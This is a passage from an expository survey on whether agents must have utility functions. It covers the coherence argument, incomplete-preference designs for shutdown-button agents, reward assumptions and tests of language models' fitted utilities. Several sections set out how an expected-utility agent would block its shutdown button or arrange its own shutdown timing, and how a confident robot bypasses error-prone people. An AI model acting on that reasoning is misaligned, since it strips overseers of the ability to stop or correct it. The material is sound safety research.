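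Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman addressed this in 1990 with a payment scheme in which only the order of people's prices mattered. The reversals persisted. They also asked participants to choose between each bet and a sure sum that lay between their two prices. Only about a tenth of the reversals involved cyclical choices. In about two thirds, people had simply overpriced the long shot, naming a price above the sure sum but choosing the sure sum over the bet. They probably did so because a question about dollars draws attention to the dollar prizes.

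### Constructed preferences or errors?

Slovic and others concluded that people often construct a preference when asked for one, rather than report one they already have. An example without gambles comes from a 1988 paper by Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic. One road safety programme would reduce casualties to 500 a year at a cost of $55 million, and another to 570 at a cost of $12 million. Two thirds of the people who chose between them picked the programme with fewer casualties. Others filled in a missing number to make the two programmes equally good, and only 4 per cent of their answers implied the same preference. When choosing, people seem to lean towards something like strict priority for the more important value, while filling in numbers makes them think about trade-offs.

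The opposing view is that each person has a utility function, which choices and prices both measure with error. The data don't fit the simplest version, in which choices and prices each go against a person's real preference with the same probability r, independently of each other. A reversal occurs when exactly one of them is wrong, so each kind of reversal has probability r(1 − r), whichever bet most people prefer. Grether and Plott's participants produced 69 reversals of one kind and 22 of the other.

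If we leave out the ties and treat all people and bets alike, unequal error rates can fit the table. They would do so if 12 per cent of real preferences were for the safer bet, and people chose wrongly 32 per cent of the time and priced the bets in the wrong order 8 per cent of the time. But people who faced the same choice twice would then switch about 43 per cent of the time. When experimenters repeat choices between gambles, participants usually switch only a fifth to a third of the time. The calculation is rough, but it shows how repeating the questions can distinguish the two views. Random errors should average out over many answers, whereas constructed preferences should leave a stable gap between methods.

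A defender of the utility function can reply that errors may be systematic, and the overpriced long shots support this. Choices between bets and sure sums were mostly consistent with each other, so perhaps they reveal people's real preferences and prices distort them. For road safety, it is harder to say which method distorts preferences. A better test is whether a utility function estimated from some methods, with a fixed correction for each method's bias, predicts how the same people will rank new options. If every change in the question requires a new function, assuming a single underlying one explains nothing.

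In 1990 the economists Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu ran a money pump on participants who reversed their preferences, and most reversals disappeared after a few rounds of losses. Those participants may have discovered their existing preferences, or they may have settled on consistent answers to avoid losing more. If they discovered existing preferences, people who start by setting prices and people who start by making choices should end up with the same rankings.

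## Must a capable AI agent have a utility function?

Some AI safety researchers argue that a sufficiently capable AI agent will behave as if it has a utility function, even if nobody builds one into it. They expect such an agent not to waste what it values, and they think only expected utility maximisers reliably avoid waste. The claim matters because a maximiser can't achieve much once it is switched off, so it usually has a reason to resist being switched off.

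### The coherence argument

An early version comes from Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, who claimed that self-improving systems will be driven to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the reasoning at length in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an essay written in 2017. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

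1. An agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility will, in some situations, follow a plan that is worse by its own lights than another open to it.
2. A sufficiently capable AI agent will not follow such plans.
3. So a sufficiently capable AI agent can be represented as maximising expected utility.

In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she has lost 3 apples and gained nothing. No fixed exchange rate fits all three trades, because she gave 4 apples for each orange and then accepted 2 apples for one orange and 3 for another. If her trades had fitted a single rate, she could not have lost fruit of one kind without gaining some of the other.

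Yudkowsky admits in a footnote that examples like this are intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, not proofs. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* similarly gives an example of circular preferences and then suggests that something general might be provable. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't supply the missing proof, since it shows what follows from the axioms, not what happens to an agent that violates them. The first premise therefore depends on finding a money pump, or something similar, for each axiom. The pumps for independence rely on disputed assumptions about how agents plan, and the pumps for completeness are even more disputed.

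### Utility functions over whole histories

The AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that we can't use the conclusion to predict anything about what an agent will do. Any behavior maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to the exact history in which the agent behaves that way and 0 to every other history. Suppose an agent pays a penny to swap mushroom pizza for pineapple, then swaps pineapple for onion and onion for mushroom. It has wasted a penny if only the final slice and the money matter, but not if it wanted to make that series of trades. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* compares this to a traveller who pays an airline for a trip that ends back at home and wouldn't be worried if the airline claimed to have pumped her for money.

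*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, by Ronny Fernandez, restates Shah's argument that maximising a utility function doesn't imply having a goal, because all behaviour maximises some utility function and not all behaviour is directed at a goal. Fernandez accepts this but thinks it misses an important connection between maximising a utility function and having a goal.

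The usual reply is that the coherence argument concerns simpler utility functions, which depend only on outcomes such as the money an agent ends up with. No function of the final slice and the money fits the pizza trades, so the claim again rules out some behavior. But this restriction adds an assumption about what the agent cares about. An agent that keeps its promises, for example, also cares about what happened earlier.

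A second reply, in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), makes a prediction in place of the logical claim. Suppose an agent doesn't mind whether it trades 10 or 15 blue balls for a red one. If it becomes more consistent, it will probably settle on trading about 12. It is very unlikely to start wanting one exact sequence of trades, or something unrelated, such as riding a dolphin. It will also work against itself less, so it will pursue its original aims more forcefully.

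AI Impacts adds that an agent will change itself under this pressure only if it can detect the inconsistency, stands to lose enough to make fixing it worthwhile, sees the loss as a reason to change, and can alter its own preferences. Its designers could also make the change. The pressure might be too weak to matter in practice. This version of the argument is more plausible than the original, but it no longer shows that a capable agent must have a utility function.

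### A money pump for incomplete preferences

Suppose an AI agent manages a charity's building budget. It prefers an 11-bed clinic to a 10-bed clinic, but has no preference between a school and either clinic. It currently has plans for the 11-bed clinic, and someone makes it two offers:

1. Swap the 11-bed clinic for the school.
2. Then swap the school for the 10-bed clinic.

The agent has no preference against either swap. If it accepts both, it ends up with the 10-bed clinic, although it could have kept the 11-bed one. It may do this even if it knew about both offers from the start.

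But the agent's preferences don't require it to accept. It merely has no reason to refuse, whereas Rhoda, Buchak's cautious agent, wants to make each of the swaps that cost her money. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that the agent can protect itself with a simple rule: never choose an option that is worse than one already turned down. Once it has given up the 11-bed clinic, the rule forbids the 10-bed clinic, so it keeps the school. Following the rule doesn't go against its preferences, because it doesn't prefer the 10-bed clinic to the school.

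Thornley also gives a general argument that the rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The rule would require the agent to act against its preferences if it forbade B for being worse than A and the agent preferred B to C. But by transitivity, C would then be worse than A too, so an agent that foresaw this would have taken A in the first place.

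The argument assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows what offers are coming, and that it can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones. If it doesn't know what offers are coming, it may still end up with something worse than it gave up, but this would be because of its ignorance, which could lead any agent to the same result.

The rule makes choices depend on the past, as resolute choice does. An agent that has turned down the 11-bed clinic must refuse the 10-bed one, while an agent with the same preferences and the same two options that hasn't turned it down may take the 10-bed one. But the rule only settles choices that the agent's preferences leave open, so it avoids the usual dilemma for resolute agents, who must either act against their present preferences or change them.

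Another worry is that each refusal rules out more options, so the agent may gradually come to act as if it had complete preferences. Sami Petersen calls this trammelling, and in 2023 worked out a more formal version of the defence. In outline, the agent discards every plan that is worse than another available plan, then follows any that remain. Petersen argued that an agent that knows the possible sequences of choices can avoid exploitation this way without being trammelled. In the example, it may still end up with either the school or the 11-bed clinic. If it later starts afresh with a choice between the school and a 10-bed clinic, it may take either. A utility maximiser willing to take either option in the first case would have to be indifferent between them, so it would always choose the school in the second.

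### Contracts that fill the gaps

An agent that isn't money-pumped can still do worse than it could have. The researcher John Wentworth defended incomplete preferences in *Why Subagents?*, but *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) retracts that defence. It argues that an agent with incomplete preferences can do better, by those same preferences, if it commits in advance to completing them.

The example is a system made up of two people, John and David, who share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. Their utilities for three of the toppings are:

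| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John blocks any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David blocks any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose only one of the two blocked swaps will become available, and each is equally likely. Without an agreement, they have an even chance of mushroom or anchovy, which is worth 2 to David and 1.5 to John. If each gives up his veto, they have an even chance of anchovy or pepperoni, which is worth 2.5 to David and 2 to John.

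If the second opportunity is three times as likely as the first, giving up both vetoes makes David worse off, at 2.25 instead of 2.5. But they can agree that David gives up his veto with a probability of only one third. The chance of anchovy then stays at three quarters, and a one-quarter chance of mushroom becomes a one-quarter chance of pepperoni, so both gain 0.25. Whichever way the randomisation turns out, a utility function now describes the pair's ranking of these toppings.

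The charity's agent is in the same position. Suppose a coin flip decides whether the agent will choose between the school and the 11-bed clinic or between the school and the 10-bed clinic, and that two utility functions describe its preferences. The first assigns 11 to the larger clinic, 10 to the smaller one, and 4 to the school. The second assigns them 3, 2, and 9, respectively.

| If offered the 11-bed clinic | If offered the 10-bed clinic | First function | Second function |
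|---|---|---|---|
| Take the school | Take the clinic | 7 | 5.5 |
| Take the clinic | Take the school | 7.5 | 6 |

Both plans give an even chance of a school, but the second gives a larger clinic when there is no school, so it is better on both functions. An agent that makes each choice arbitrarily when it arises might follow the first plan. Thornley's rule wouldn't prevent this, because the agent never turns down the 11-bed clinic before choosing the 10-bed one.

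This is a weaker criticism than a money pump. However the coin lands, the first plan gives the agent an outcome it doesn't rank below the one the second plan would have given it. The first plan is worse only when you compare the plans as lotteries, before the toss. Hare's two boxes have the same structure, so anyone who thinks you may refuse the extra $20 there can also deny that this agent has done anything wrong. But if you should take the $20, the agent should follow the second plan.

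*Why Not Subagents?* lists several weak points in its argument. John and David ignore later offers when they trade, yet they sign the contract because of those offers. If they looked ahead, they might accept a topping they disliked in order to swap it for a better one, and the argument would have to use values that change over time. They might also disagree about which opportunities are likely, so that no contract would attract both. The post presents its argument as an intuitive sketch that someone else should make rigorous.

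### What the complete class theorem adds

For a proof that undominated behaviour must look like expected utility maximisation, Yudkowsky appeals to the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem. Suppose an agent doesn't know whether it will rain and can follow one of three policies:

| Policy | Utility if it rains | Utility if it is dry |
|---|---|---|
| Carry an umbrella | 10 | 0 |
| Wear sunglasses | 0 | 10 |
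| Stay indoors | 4 | 4 |

A coin toss between the first two policies has an expected utility of 5 in either weather, so staying indoors is dominated. If staying indoors had a utility of 6 instead, it would be undominated and would be the best policy for an agent that thought rain had a probability of one half. According to the theorem, any undominated policy in a finite problem like this one maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities.

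The table already contains a utility for each policy in each kind of weather. The theorem assumes these utilities and derives only the probabilities. Thornley therefore objects that the theorem assumes completeness and can't be used to establish it.

A similar result does hold for an agent with several utility functions. If it can randomise between plans, any undominated plan maximises some weighted average of the functions. But the weights may differ from one problem to the next, so the result doesn't give the agent one utility function for all its choices. It would do so only if the agent treated everything it will ever face as a single problem and chose one plan for all of it. Thoma's argument about long series of choices supports the same conclusion.

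So each side is partly right. Incomplete preferences don't expose a careful agent to a sure loss, but an agent that also wants the best lottery over its whole future has a reason to act as if its preferences were complete.

### Would a capable agent avoid every loss?

The second premise of the coherence argument is also open to doubt. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examines the case for expecting artificial general intelligence (AI roughly as cognitively capable as people) to maximise expected utility.

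Bales points out that nobody has found a true money pump for the continuity axiom. The closest candidate is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent risk of some disaster, and will also pay a penny to avoid a 1 per cent risk, a 0.1 per cent risk and so on. The agent gets a smaller benefit for each penny, but it always gets something, so it suffers no guaranteed loss. Bales differs from Thornley on completeness, and suspects that the money pump for that axiom works if the aim is to model how an AI system behaves, but does not develop the point.

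Developers will certainly put a lot of effort into making AI systems competent, and exploitable preferences can interfere with competence. But Bales argues that the drawbacks of making an agent fully immune to exploitation probably outweigh the benefits. A flaw in an agent's preferences does no harm unless someone knows about it, wants to use it and has the right things to trade. Obeying the axioms also doesn't protect an agent against lies or threats. Company boards compete fiercely, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclical preferences.

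Immunity also has drawbacks. The effort of achieving it could go into something more useful, such as understanding financial markets. Calculating expected utilities over a detailed description of the world is computationally intractable, so an agent would have to simplify that description or approximate the calculation. And if an AI system with cyclical preferences trains its successor, removing the cycle means giving the successor a preference that the original doesn't share. The successor may then use resources on things the original considers worthless.

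Bales concludes that avoiding exploitation will push AI systems towards expected utility maximisation, especially in situations they often face or where exploitation is a serious risk. Yudkowsky argues that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation, but that an AI system will look coherent to people who can't spot its mistakes. This supports using utility functions to predict such a system where we can't see its mistakes, though it doesn't show that its preferences are complete.

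### Agents with no preference about when they shut down

The dispute over completeness matters in practice because Thornley wants to use gaps in an agent's preferences to keep it safe. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) summarises two of Thornley's results about agents with a shutdown button. First, an agent that prefers the button pressed, or prefers it unpressed, will try to bring about the outcome it prefers. Second, an agent that discriminates finely enough between outcomes to be useful will often have one of these preferences.

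Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which they shut down at the same time. For example, an agent that writes reports would prefer writing ten to writing nine if it were going to run for two days either way, but would have no preference between running for one day and running for two, however many reports it wrote in each. Adding a few reports to the longer run wouldn't make the agent prefer it, so this lack of preference isn't indifference.

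To cover uncertain shutdown times, the agent compares its options separately for each possible time. Suppose it can leave the button alone or spend some of its working time blocking it:

| | Chance of one day | Reports in one day | Chance of two days | Reports in two days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 50% | 5 | 50% | 10 |
| Block the button | 10% | 4 | 90% | 9 |

An agent that maximises the expected number of reports will block the button, because blocking raises the average from 7.5 reports to 8.5. Blocking would leave Thornley's agent with fewer reports whether it runs for one day or two, so it doesn't block the button. For the same reason, it won't give up reports to be shut down early. In 2025, Thornley argued that agents of this kind can still be useful, because they can weigh their options as usual while ignoring how their actions change the probabilities of different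 shutdown times.

In 2024, Thornley and colleagues tested a training method in which an agent plays the same short game many times without remembering earlier rounds. The agent can make each round short or long. Its reward depends on the share of coins it collects out of those available in a round of that length, so extra coins in the long round give it no reason to prefer that length. The reward also falls each time the agent repeats a length.

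In a simplified version with two rounds, an agent that collects every coin gets a reward of 1 in the first round. In the second, it gets 1 if it chooses a different length and 0.9 if it repeats the first. An agent that always chooses the same length gets 1.9 in total. One that chooses at random gets 1.95 on average, which is the best an agent with no memory can do. The training therefore rewards the agent for choosing between lengths at random while doing well at whichever length it chooses.

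In small grid worlds, agents trained this way chose between lengths nearly at random and collected most of the available coins. But these agents were very simple, and each learned a table of choices for its own grid. The results show that the reward can produce the intended pattern, but not that a capable agent would follow it in unfamiliar situations. Choosing at random during training is also only indirect evidence that an agent lacks a preference.

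Another doubt is whether an agent would leave the shutdown time alone when changing it has no downside. An agent with no preference against blocking the button might block it by chance, or as a side effect of something useful. If moving to another computer speeds up the agent's work and also disconnects the button, an agent that compares the options separately for each shutdown time will favour the move.

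The argument about contracts raises a deeper problem. Suppose the agent can write 6 reports in a one-day run if the work is easy and 5 if it is hard, and 10 in a two-day run in either case. Easy and hard work are equally common, and people shut the agent down after one day half the time, regardless of difficulty, so its one-day runs average 5.5 reports. If the agent instead arranged to be stopped early whenever the work was easy and never when it was hard, the chance of stopping early would still be one half, but its one-day runs would produce 6 reports. That plan is better by the agent's own standard, so an agent that planned far enough ahead would have a reason to interfere with the button.

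The 2024 training method gives no reward for such a plan, because writing 5 of 5 possible reports counts the same as writing 6 of 6. So whether a trained agent would avoid the plan depends on which preferences it learns. *Why Not Subagents?* concludes that anyone who wants to use incomplete preferences for safety has to find a way around its argument. Choosing case by case is one way, but an agent that does this sometimes misses a better plan.

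### Deferring to people who can't rank their options

Benavoli and colleagues also argue for incomplete preferences, but they mean the preferences of the person the AI system helps. They build on a model by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in which a robot wants only what a person wants, but doesn't know exactly what that is. The robot can act at once, do nothing, or propose an action and let the person decide.

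Suppose the robot thinks its action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6 to the person, and doing nothing is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Letting the person decide is worth 5 if she never makes mistakes, and 3.4 if she makes the wrong choice 20 per cent of the time, so the robot should let her decide. But if the robot is certain that the action is worth 2, letting the same error-prone person decide is worth only 1.6, so it should act at once. A robot that is certain what people want will therefore bypass anyone who makes mistakes.

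Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned a person's utility function from 30 error-prone choices. When the robot used only a single best estimate of her utilities, it never let her decide, but it often did when it tracked its uncertainty, even approximately.

Incompleteness matters because developers usually train AI systems on forced choices, in which people have to say which of two answers is better. Someone with two conflicting values may weigh them differently each time, and so choose differently between the same two answers. A robot that assumes she has one utility function will interpret this as her making mistakes, and if it has no uncertainty, it will act without letting her decide. If she can instead say that she is unable to rank the answers, and the robot learns a set of utility functions for her, letting her decide is never worse than acting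 without her, provided she is fully rational.

This is a good reason to let people report gaps in their preferences, but the result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. A robot that is uncertain enough may let a person decide even if it wrongly assumes that she has complete preferences. And if the robot uses several utility functions, it often can't rank letting her decide against acting alone, so something else has to determine what it does.

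### Giving the shutdown command strict priority

For the shutdown problem itself, Benavoli and colleagues keep completeness and give up continuity. Their model describes an action by whether the robot shuts down and how well it does its task. They assume that preferences about one part don't depend on the other, so the utilities of the two parts can be added. The robot gets a bonus for following the person's instruction on whether to shut down.

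The bonus for obeying has to be larger than anything the robot could gain by disobeying. Suppose the bonus is 100 and each task is worth 30. Ignoring a shutdown command to finish three tasks would gain 90, so the robot obeys. Finishing four would gain 120, so it would disobey. No finite bonus is large enough for every number of tasks. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because all obedient actions would then have the same infinite utility, even if some involved better work than others. Benavoli and colleagues therefore use an ordered list of two utilities. The first is for obeying the command, and the second is for the task and only breaks ties in the first.

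This gives the robot a clear reason to obey without making it useless, but strict priority is harder to apply when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues point out that a robot that gave strict priority to not killing anyone might refuse to drive a car, since driving always risks a fatal accident. They think shutdown is an easier case, because the command is clear and people can prepare for its effects, as pilots do when an autopilot switches off.

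But almost anything a robot does might slightly change the chance that a future shutdown command works, so its task may hardly ever affect its choices, as with an agent that puts survival first. The model avoids this problem because each action either obeys the command or doesn't. It also takes the command as given, so it doesn't cover a robot that influences whether people want to shut it down. Benavoli and colleagues leave the effects of time and the practical design of such a robot to future work. If there were a limit to what the robot could gain from its tasks, a large finite bonus for obeying would be enough, and the robot could keep an ordinary utility function.

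### What a single reward assumes

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise a reward, usually a single number that it receives after each step. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of such a number. In 2023, Michael Bowling and colleagues worked out that this holds only if the agent's preferences over possible futures satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and a fifth about time.

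The extra axiom lets the utility of a future be built up step by step. If t is the next step and A is everything that follows it, then

U(t, then A) = r(t) + γ(t) × U(A),

where r(t) is the reward for the step and γ(t) is a discount on what comes later. Putting the same step in front of two futures must therefore multiply the difference in their utilities by γ(t), whatever the futures are. A robot that wants to visit every room once breaks this rule if it can't observe where it has been. It may prefer the kitchen to the hall at first, but the hall to the kitchen after a visit to the kitchen. Recording the rooms it has visited as part of its situation solves the problem.

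Designers who train an agent on a single reward assume the axioms when they choose that objective, so the agent is not evidence that capable agents must obey them. Training may also fail to produce an agent that maximises the reward. Researchers who want an agent to have other preferences have to change the objective.

Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning replaces the average total reward with a more cautious objective. A common choice is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10 per cent. CVaR is a case of rank-dependent utility. For the worst 10 per cent, w(p) is 0 up to p = 0.9 and then rises in a straight line to 1. Because w is flat up to that point, the agent ignores many improvements to its better outcomes. Buchak's theory forbids ignoring them.

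Like Rhoda, such an agent may not want to carry out its plans. Suppose it cares about the average of the worst half of outcomes. It has a 50 per cent chance of getting 10 whatever it does. Otherwise, it chooses between 4 for certain and an even chance of 10 or 0. At the start, it prefers the plan to gamble. That plan gives a 25 per cent chance of 0 and a 75 per cent chance of 10, so the worst half averages 5, compared with 4 for the plan to take the 4. But once the agent knows that it has to choose, the worst half of the gamble is 0, so it prefers the 4.

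This is a problem for the standard algorithms, which work out the best action in each situation independently of what might have happened instead. In 2023, Jia Lin Hau and colleagues showed that a popular way of calculating CVaR one step at a time can miss the best policy, however fine the calculation. One alternative is to fix a target at the start, here 10, and maximise the expected total reward, counting any total above the target as equal to it. The agent then gambles as planned. It is now an expected utility maximiser for this problem, although another problem may need a different target and so a different utility function.

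Multi-objective methods use several rewards, such as one for speed and one for safety. Some methods find the set of policies that no other policy beats on every reward and leave the choice to a person, so the preferences stay incomplete until that person decides. Others put the rewards in strict order of priority. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate found in 2023 that a single reward for each step can't express most multi-objective or risk-sensitive tasks. For example, no such reward makes an agent maximise the lower of its speed and safety totals in every environment. These methods show that engineers can build agents without assuming a single utility function over total reward. But someone still has to choose one policy, and if no other policy beats it on every reward and random mixtures of policies are allowed, it also maximises some weighted sum of the rewards.

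## Do language models choose as if they had a utility function?

Developers train language models to predict text and then to give answers that people rate highly. Nobody writes a utility function over states of the world into them, but researchers can check whether the models' choices fit one. A good fit might mean only that a model ranks outcomes consistently. It takes more evidence to show that the sizes of the gaps between its utilities are meaningful, and still more to show that the model acts to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly.

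### Utilities fitted to pairwise choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They gave 23 models many pairs of these descriptions and asked each model to answer "A" or "B" to show which state it would prefer. They repeated the questions, swapped the order of the options, and counted how often the model chose each one.

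They then fitted Thurstone's model, giving the appeal of each outcome x a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x 84 per cent of the time.

This formula fitted the choices of larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of options formed a cycle. Coin flips would produce cycles in 25 per cent of triples, so this is good evidence that these models rank the options in a consistent order. But the measure of fit depends only on which of two options a model chooses more often, so any other set of utilities in the same order would score equally well.

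A test with lotteries also depends on the spacing between utilities. Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared them with the average utility of the prizes. They did the same for uncertain events whose probabilities the model had to judge, such as a party winning an election. In both cases, the gap was smaller in more capable models. For the uncertain events, its correlation with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was −0.68. This suggests that the scales from choice frequencies and gambles converge, which is some evidence for a cardinal scale. However, an average error can't show whether the remaining gap is random or follows a weighting function.

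The best-known results are exchange rates between lives. For each country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve

U(N) = a ln N + b

to the utility of saving N lives, and found that GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 American lives for one Japanese life. Such rates are sensitive to the slope a. If both countries have the same slope, a rate of 10 to 1 means that their values of b differ by 2.3a. Had the model's choices responded half as strongly to the number of lives, the same difference in b would have given a rate of 100 to 1. An extreme rate may therefore reflect insensitivity to numbers as much as favouritism.

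Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. So the ranking isn't only a product of the A-or-B format, though naming a painting is still stating a preference.

### What forced choices hide

A forced choice can't show that a model is unable to rank two options. Suppose a model chooses each option half the time. It may be indifferent, it may be unable to rank them, or it may answer "A" whatever the options are. The fitted utilities are equal in all three cases. Mazeika and colleagues treat growing decisiveness as a sign that preferences are becoming complete, but a decisive model may also have incomplete preferences, because an agent with several conflicting utility functions can make every choice by averaging them.

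Researchers could let models answer "I don't know how I rank them", as Nielsen and Rigotti did with people, and check whether a small improvement to one option changes the answer. But a model might decline to rank two options because its training rewarded neutral answers, so the test would also need to show that the model makes its other choices as if it had no ranking of the two.

Researchers often measure language models' cultural attitudes with surveys designed for people. This assumes that the results describe the model and not the design of the test, that agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others, and that prompts can reliably make a model represent a culture. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested these assumptions in *Randomness, Not Representation* and concluded that the survey-based methods have significant limitations. The first assumption matters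 just as much for measuring utilities. Swapping the order of two options removes one effect of format, but a model's ranking could still depend on the wording or on having to choose at all.

### Preferences as incentives

If fitted utilities describe what a model is trying to achieve, the model should work harder for outcomes it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman tested this with seven newer models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026). They first fitted a separate ranking for each model in each of four domains: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and public policies. The rankings predicted choices not used in the fitting with a mean accuracy of 0.944 and a minimum of 0.889. This confirms that the models have a consistent order within each domain, though it doesn't test comparisons between domains.

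The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese into English. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models judged which piece was better without seeing the promised outcome. Further comparisons tested whether anything in a prompt could change the quality of the work.

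| First prompt | Second prompt | First prompt's work judged better | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Urges the model to do its best | No such urging | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome mentioned | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

High-ranked outcomes made no detectable difference to the quality of the work, either overall or in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. Urging the model to do its best improved quality in 25 of the 28.

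Both prompts in the second row promised money for a children's hospital, yet the models did better work when urged to, so they hadn't been doing their best for the hospital. This is evidence against one defense of the utilities, that a model with no reason to save effort should do its best for any outcome better than nothing, so a high-ranked outcome adds no motivation. The results don't rule out another defense, that the models didn't believe anyone would fund the outcomes. The harmful outcomes did lower quality, which suggests that a promised consequence can matter, but Zhou and Ackerman picked causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so the effect may be a learned reaction to harmful content.

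Zhou and Ackerman accept that the rankings may affect some behaviour. They cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their advice about donations and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. Fitted utilities may therefore help predict what a model recommends when a task is about the outcomes themselves, but they are poor evidence that the model has an aim it will pursue through other tasks.

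### Testing the axioms

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested twelve models on choices between investment portfolios. Each prompt gave the expected return and standard deviation of two portfolios, and the model had to answer with a single letter. None of the models could reason in writing first, so the results concern quick answers.

A language model assigns a score, called a logit, to every word or part of a word that could come next. At the standard setting, the probability of each is proportional to the exponential of its logit. The difference between the logits of "A" and "B" is therefore the logarithm of the odds of choosing A over B, as in the Bradley–Terry formula, and Buchanan and Foster read the logits as utilities. The formula alone is not evidence of preferences, because it also applies when a model names the capital of France.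 The test is whether the utilities stay the same from one prompt to another.

The table gives some of the scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Model | Answers with a listed letter | Treats identical portfolios alike | Transitivity | Ignores irrelevant alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 |
| GPT-4o | 0.998 | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.970 | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 |
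| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.964 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.758 | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.902 | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 |

Buchanan and Foster call the first score completeness, and it is nearly perfect for most models. It measures only how often a model gives one of the permitted answers. A model that picked letters at random would score 1, so a high score is not evidence that a model can rank every pair of portfolios.

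The second score shows position bias. When both letters stood for the same portfolio, most models strongly favoured one letter, usually the first. To remove this bias from the other tests, Buchanan and Foster presented each pair in both orders. Suppose the first position adds 3 to an option's logit, and portfolio X has a logit 1 higher than Y on its merits. X leads by 4 when it comes first and trails by 2 when it comes second. Half the difference between 4 and −2 gives the bias, 3, and half their sum gives the preference, 1. This model ranks X above Y, but someone who asked only once would almost always get whichever portfolio came first. Buchanan and Foster report that in practice the bias decides the choice only when the portfolios are nearly identical.

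With the bias removed, all twelve models preferred a portfolio with a higher return and less risk, and their rankings were mostly transitive. The weakest results came from adding a third portfolio that was worse than both others. Under the independence of irrelevant alternatives, this should leave the odds between the first two unchanged. A score of 0.122 corresponds to the odds changing by a factor of about 15, and a score of 0.920 to a change of about 17 per cent. The order of the two portfolios usually stayed the same, but the apparent strength of the preference changed. This is a serious problem for treating logit differences as a cardinal scale, because the same two portfolios can be close together on one menu and far apart on another.

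This rule differs from the independence axiom of expected utility theory. The third portfolio is an extra option on the menu, while the third lottery in the axiom is something the agent may receive whichever option it chooses. Rhoda, Buchak's cautious agent, breaks the axiom, but adding a worse option to the menu would never change her choice. An agent could also rank all lotteries by expected utility and still choose less consistently from longer menus. Buchanan and Foster's results therefore don't show whether models weight probabilities.

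### Attitudes to risk

Buchanan and Foster also estimated how much risk each model would accept for a higher return. They gave a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in per cent, the value

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

which is the expected value of the utility function u(x) = x − βx². Every model had a positive β and so disliked risk, but the estimates ranged from 0.0031 to 0.0114. Take a portfolio with a return of 6 per cent and a standard deviation of 10, and another with a return of 12 per cent and a standard deviation of 30. The least cautious model values the first at 5.6 and the second at 8.8, while the most cautious values them at 4.4 and 0.1.

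The formula is an approximation and can't hold for all returns. For the most cautious model, the fitted utility peaks at a return of 44 per cent and then falls, which implies that the model would prefer a sure 44 per cent to a sure 60. Buchanan and Foster also trained one model to have a chosen value of β, and its later choices matched the target closely. A developer can therefore change a language model's measured attitude to risk.

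Older experiments gave models the questions psychologists had used to find departures from expected utility in people. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) did this with models from 2023 and 2024. One pair of questions comes from Kahneman and Tversky. In the first, you receive $1,000 and then choose between a sure $500 more and an even chance of $1,000 more. In the second, you receive $2,000 and then choose between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. The final amounts are the same in both questions, but most people take the sure option in the first and gamble in the second.

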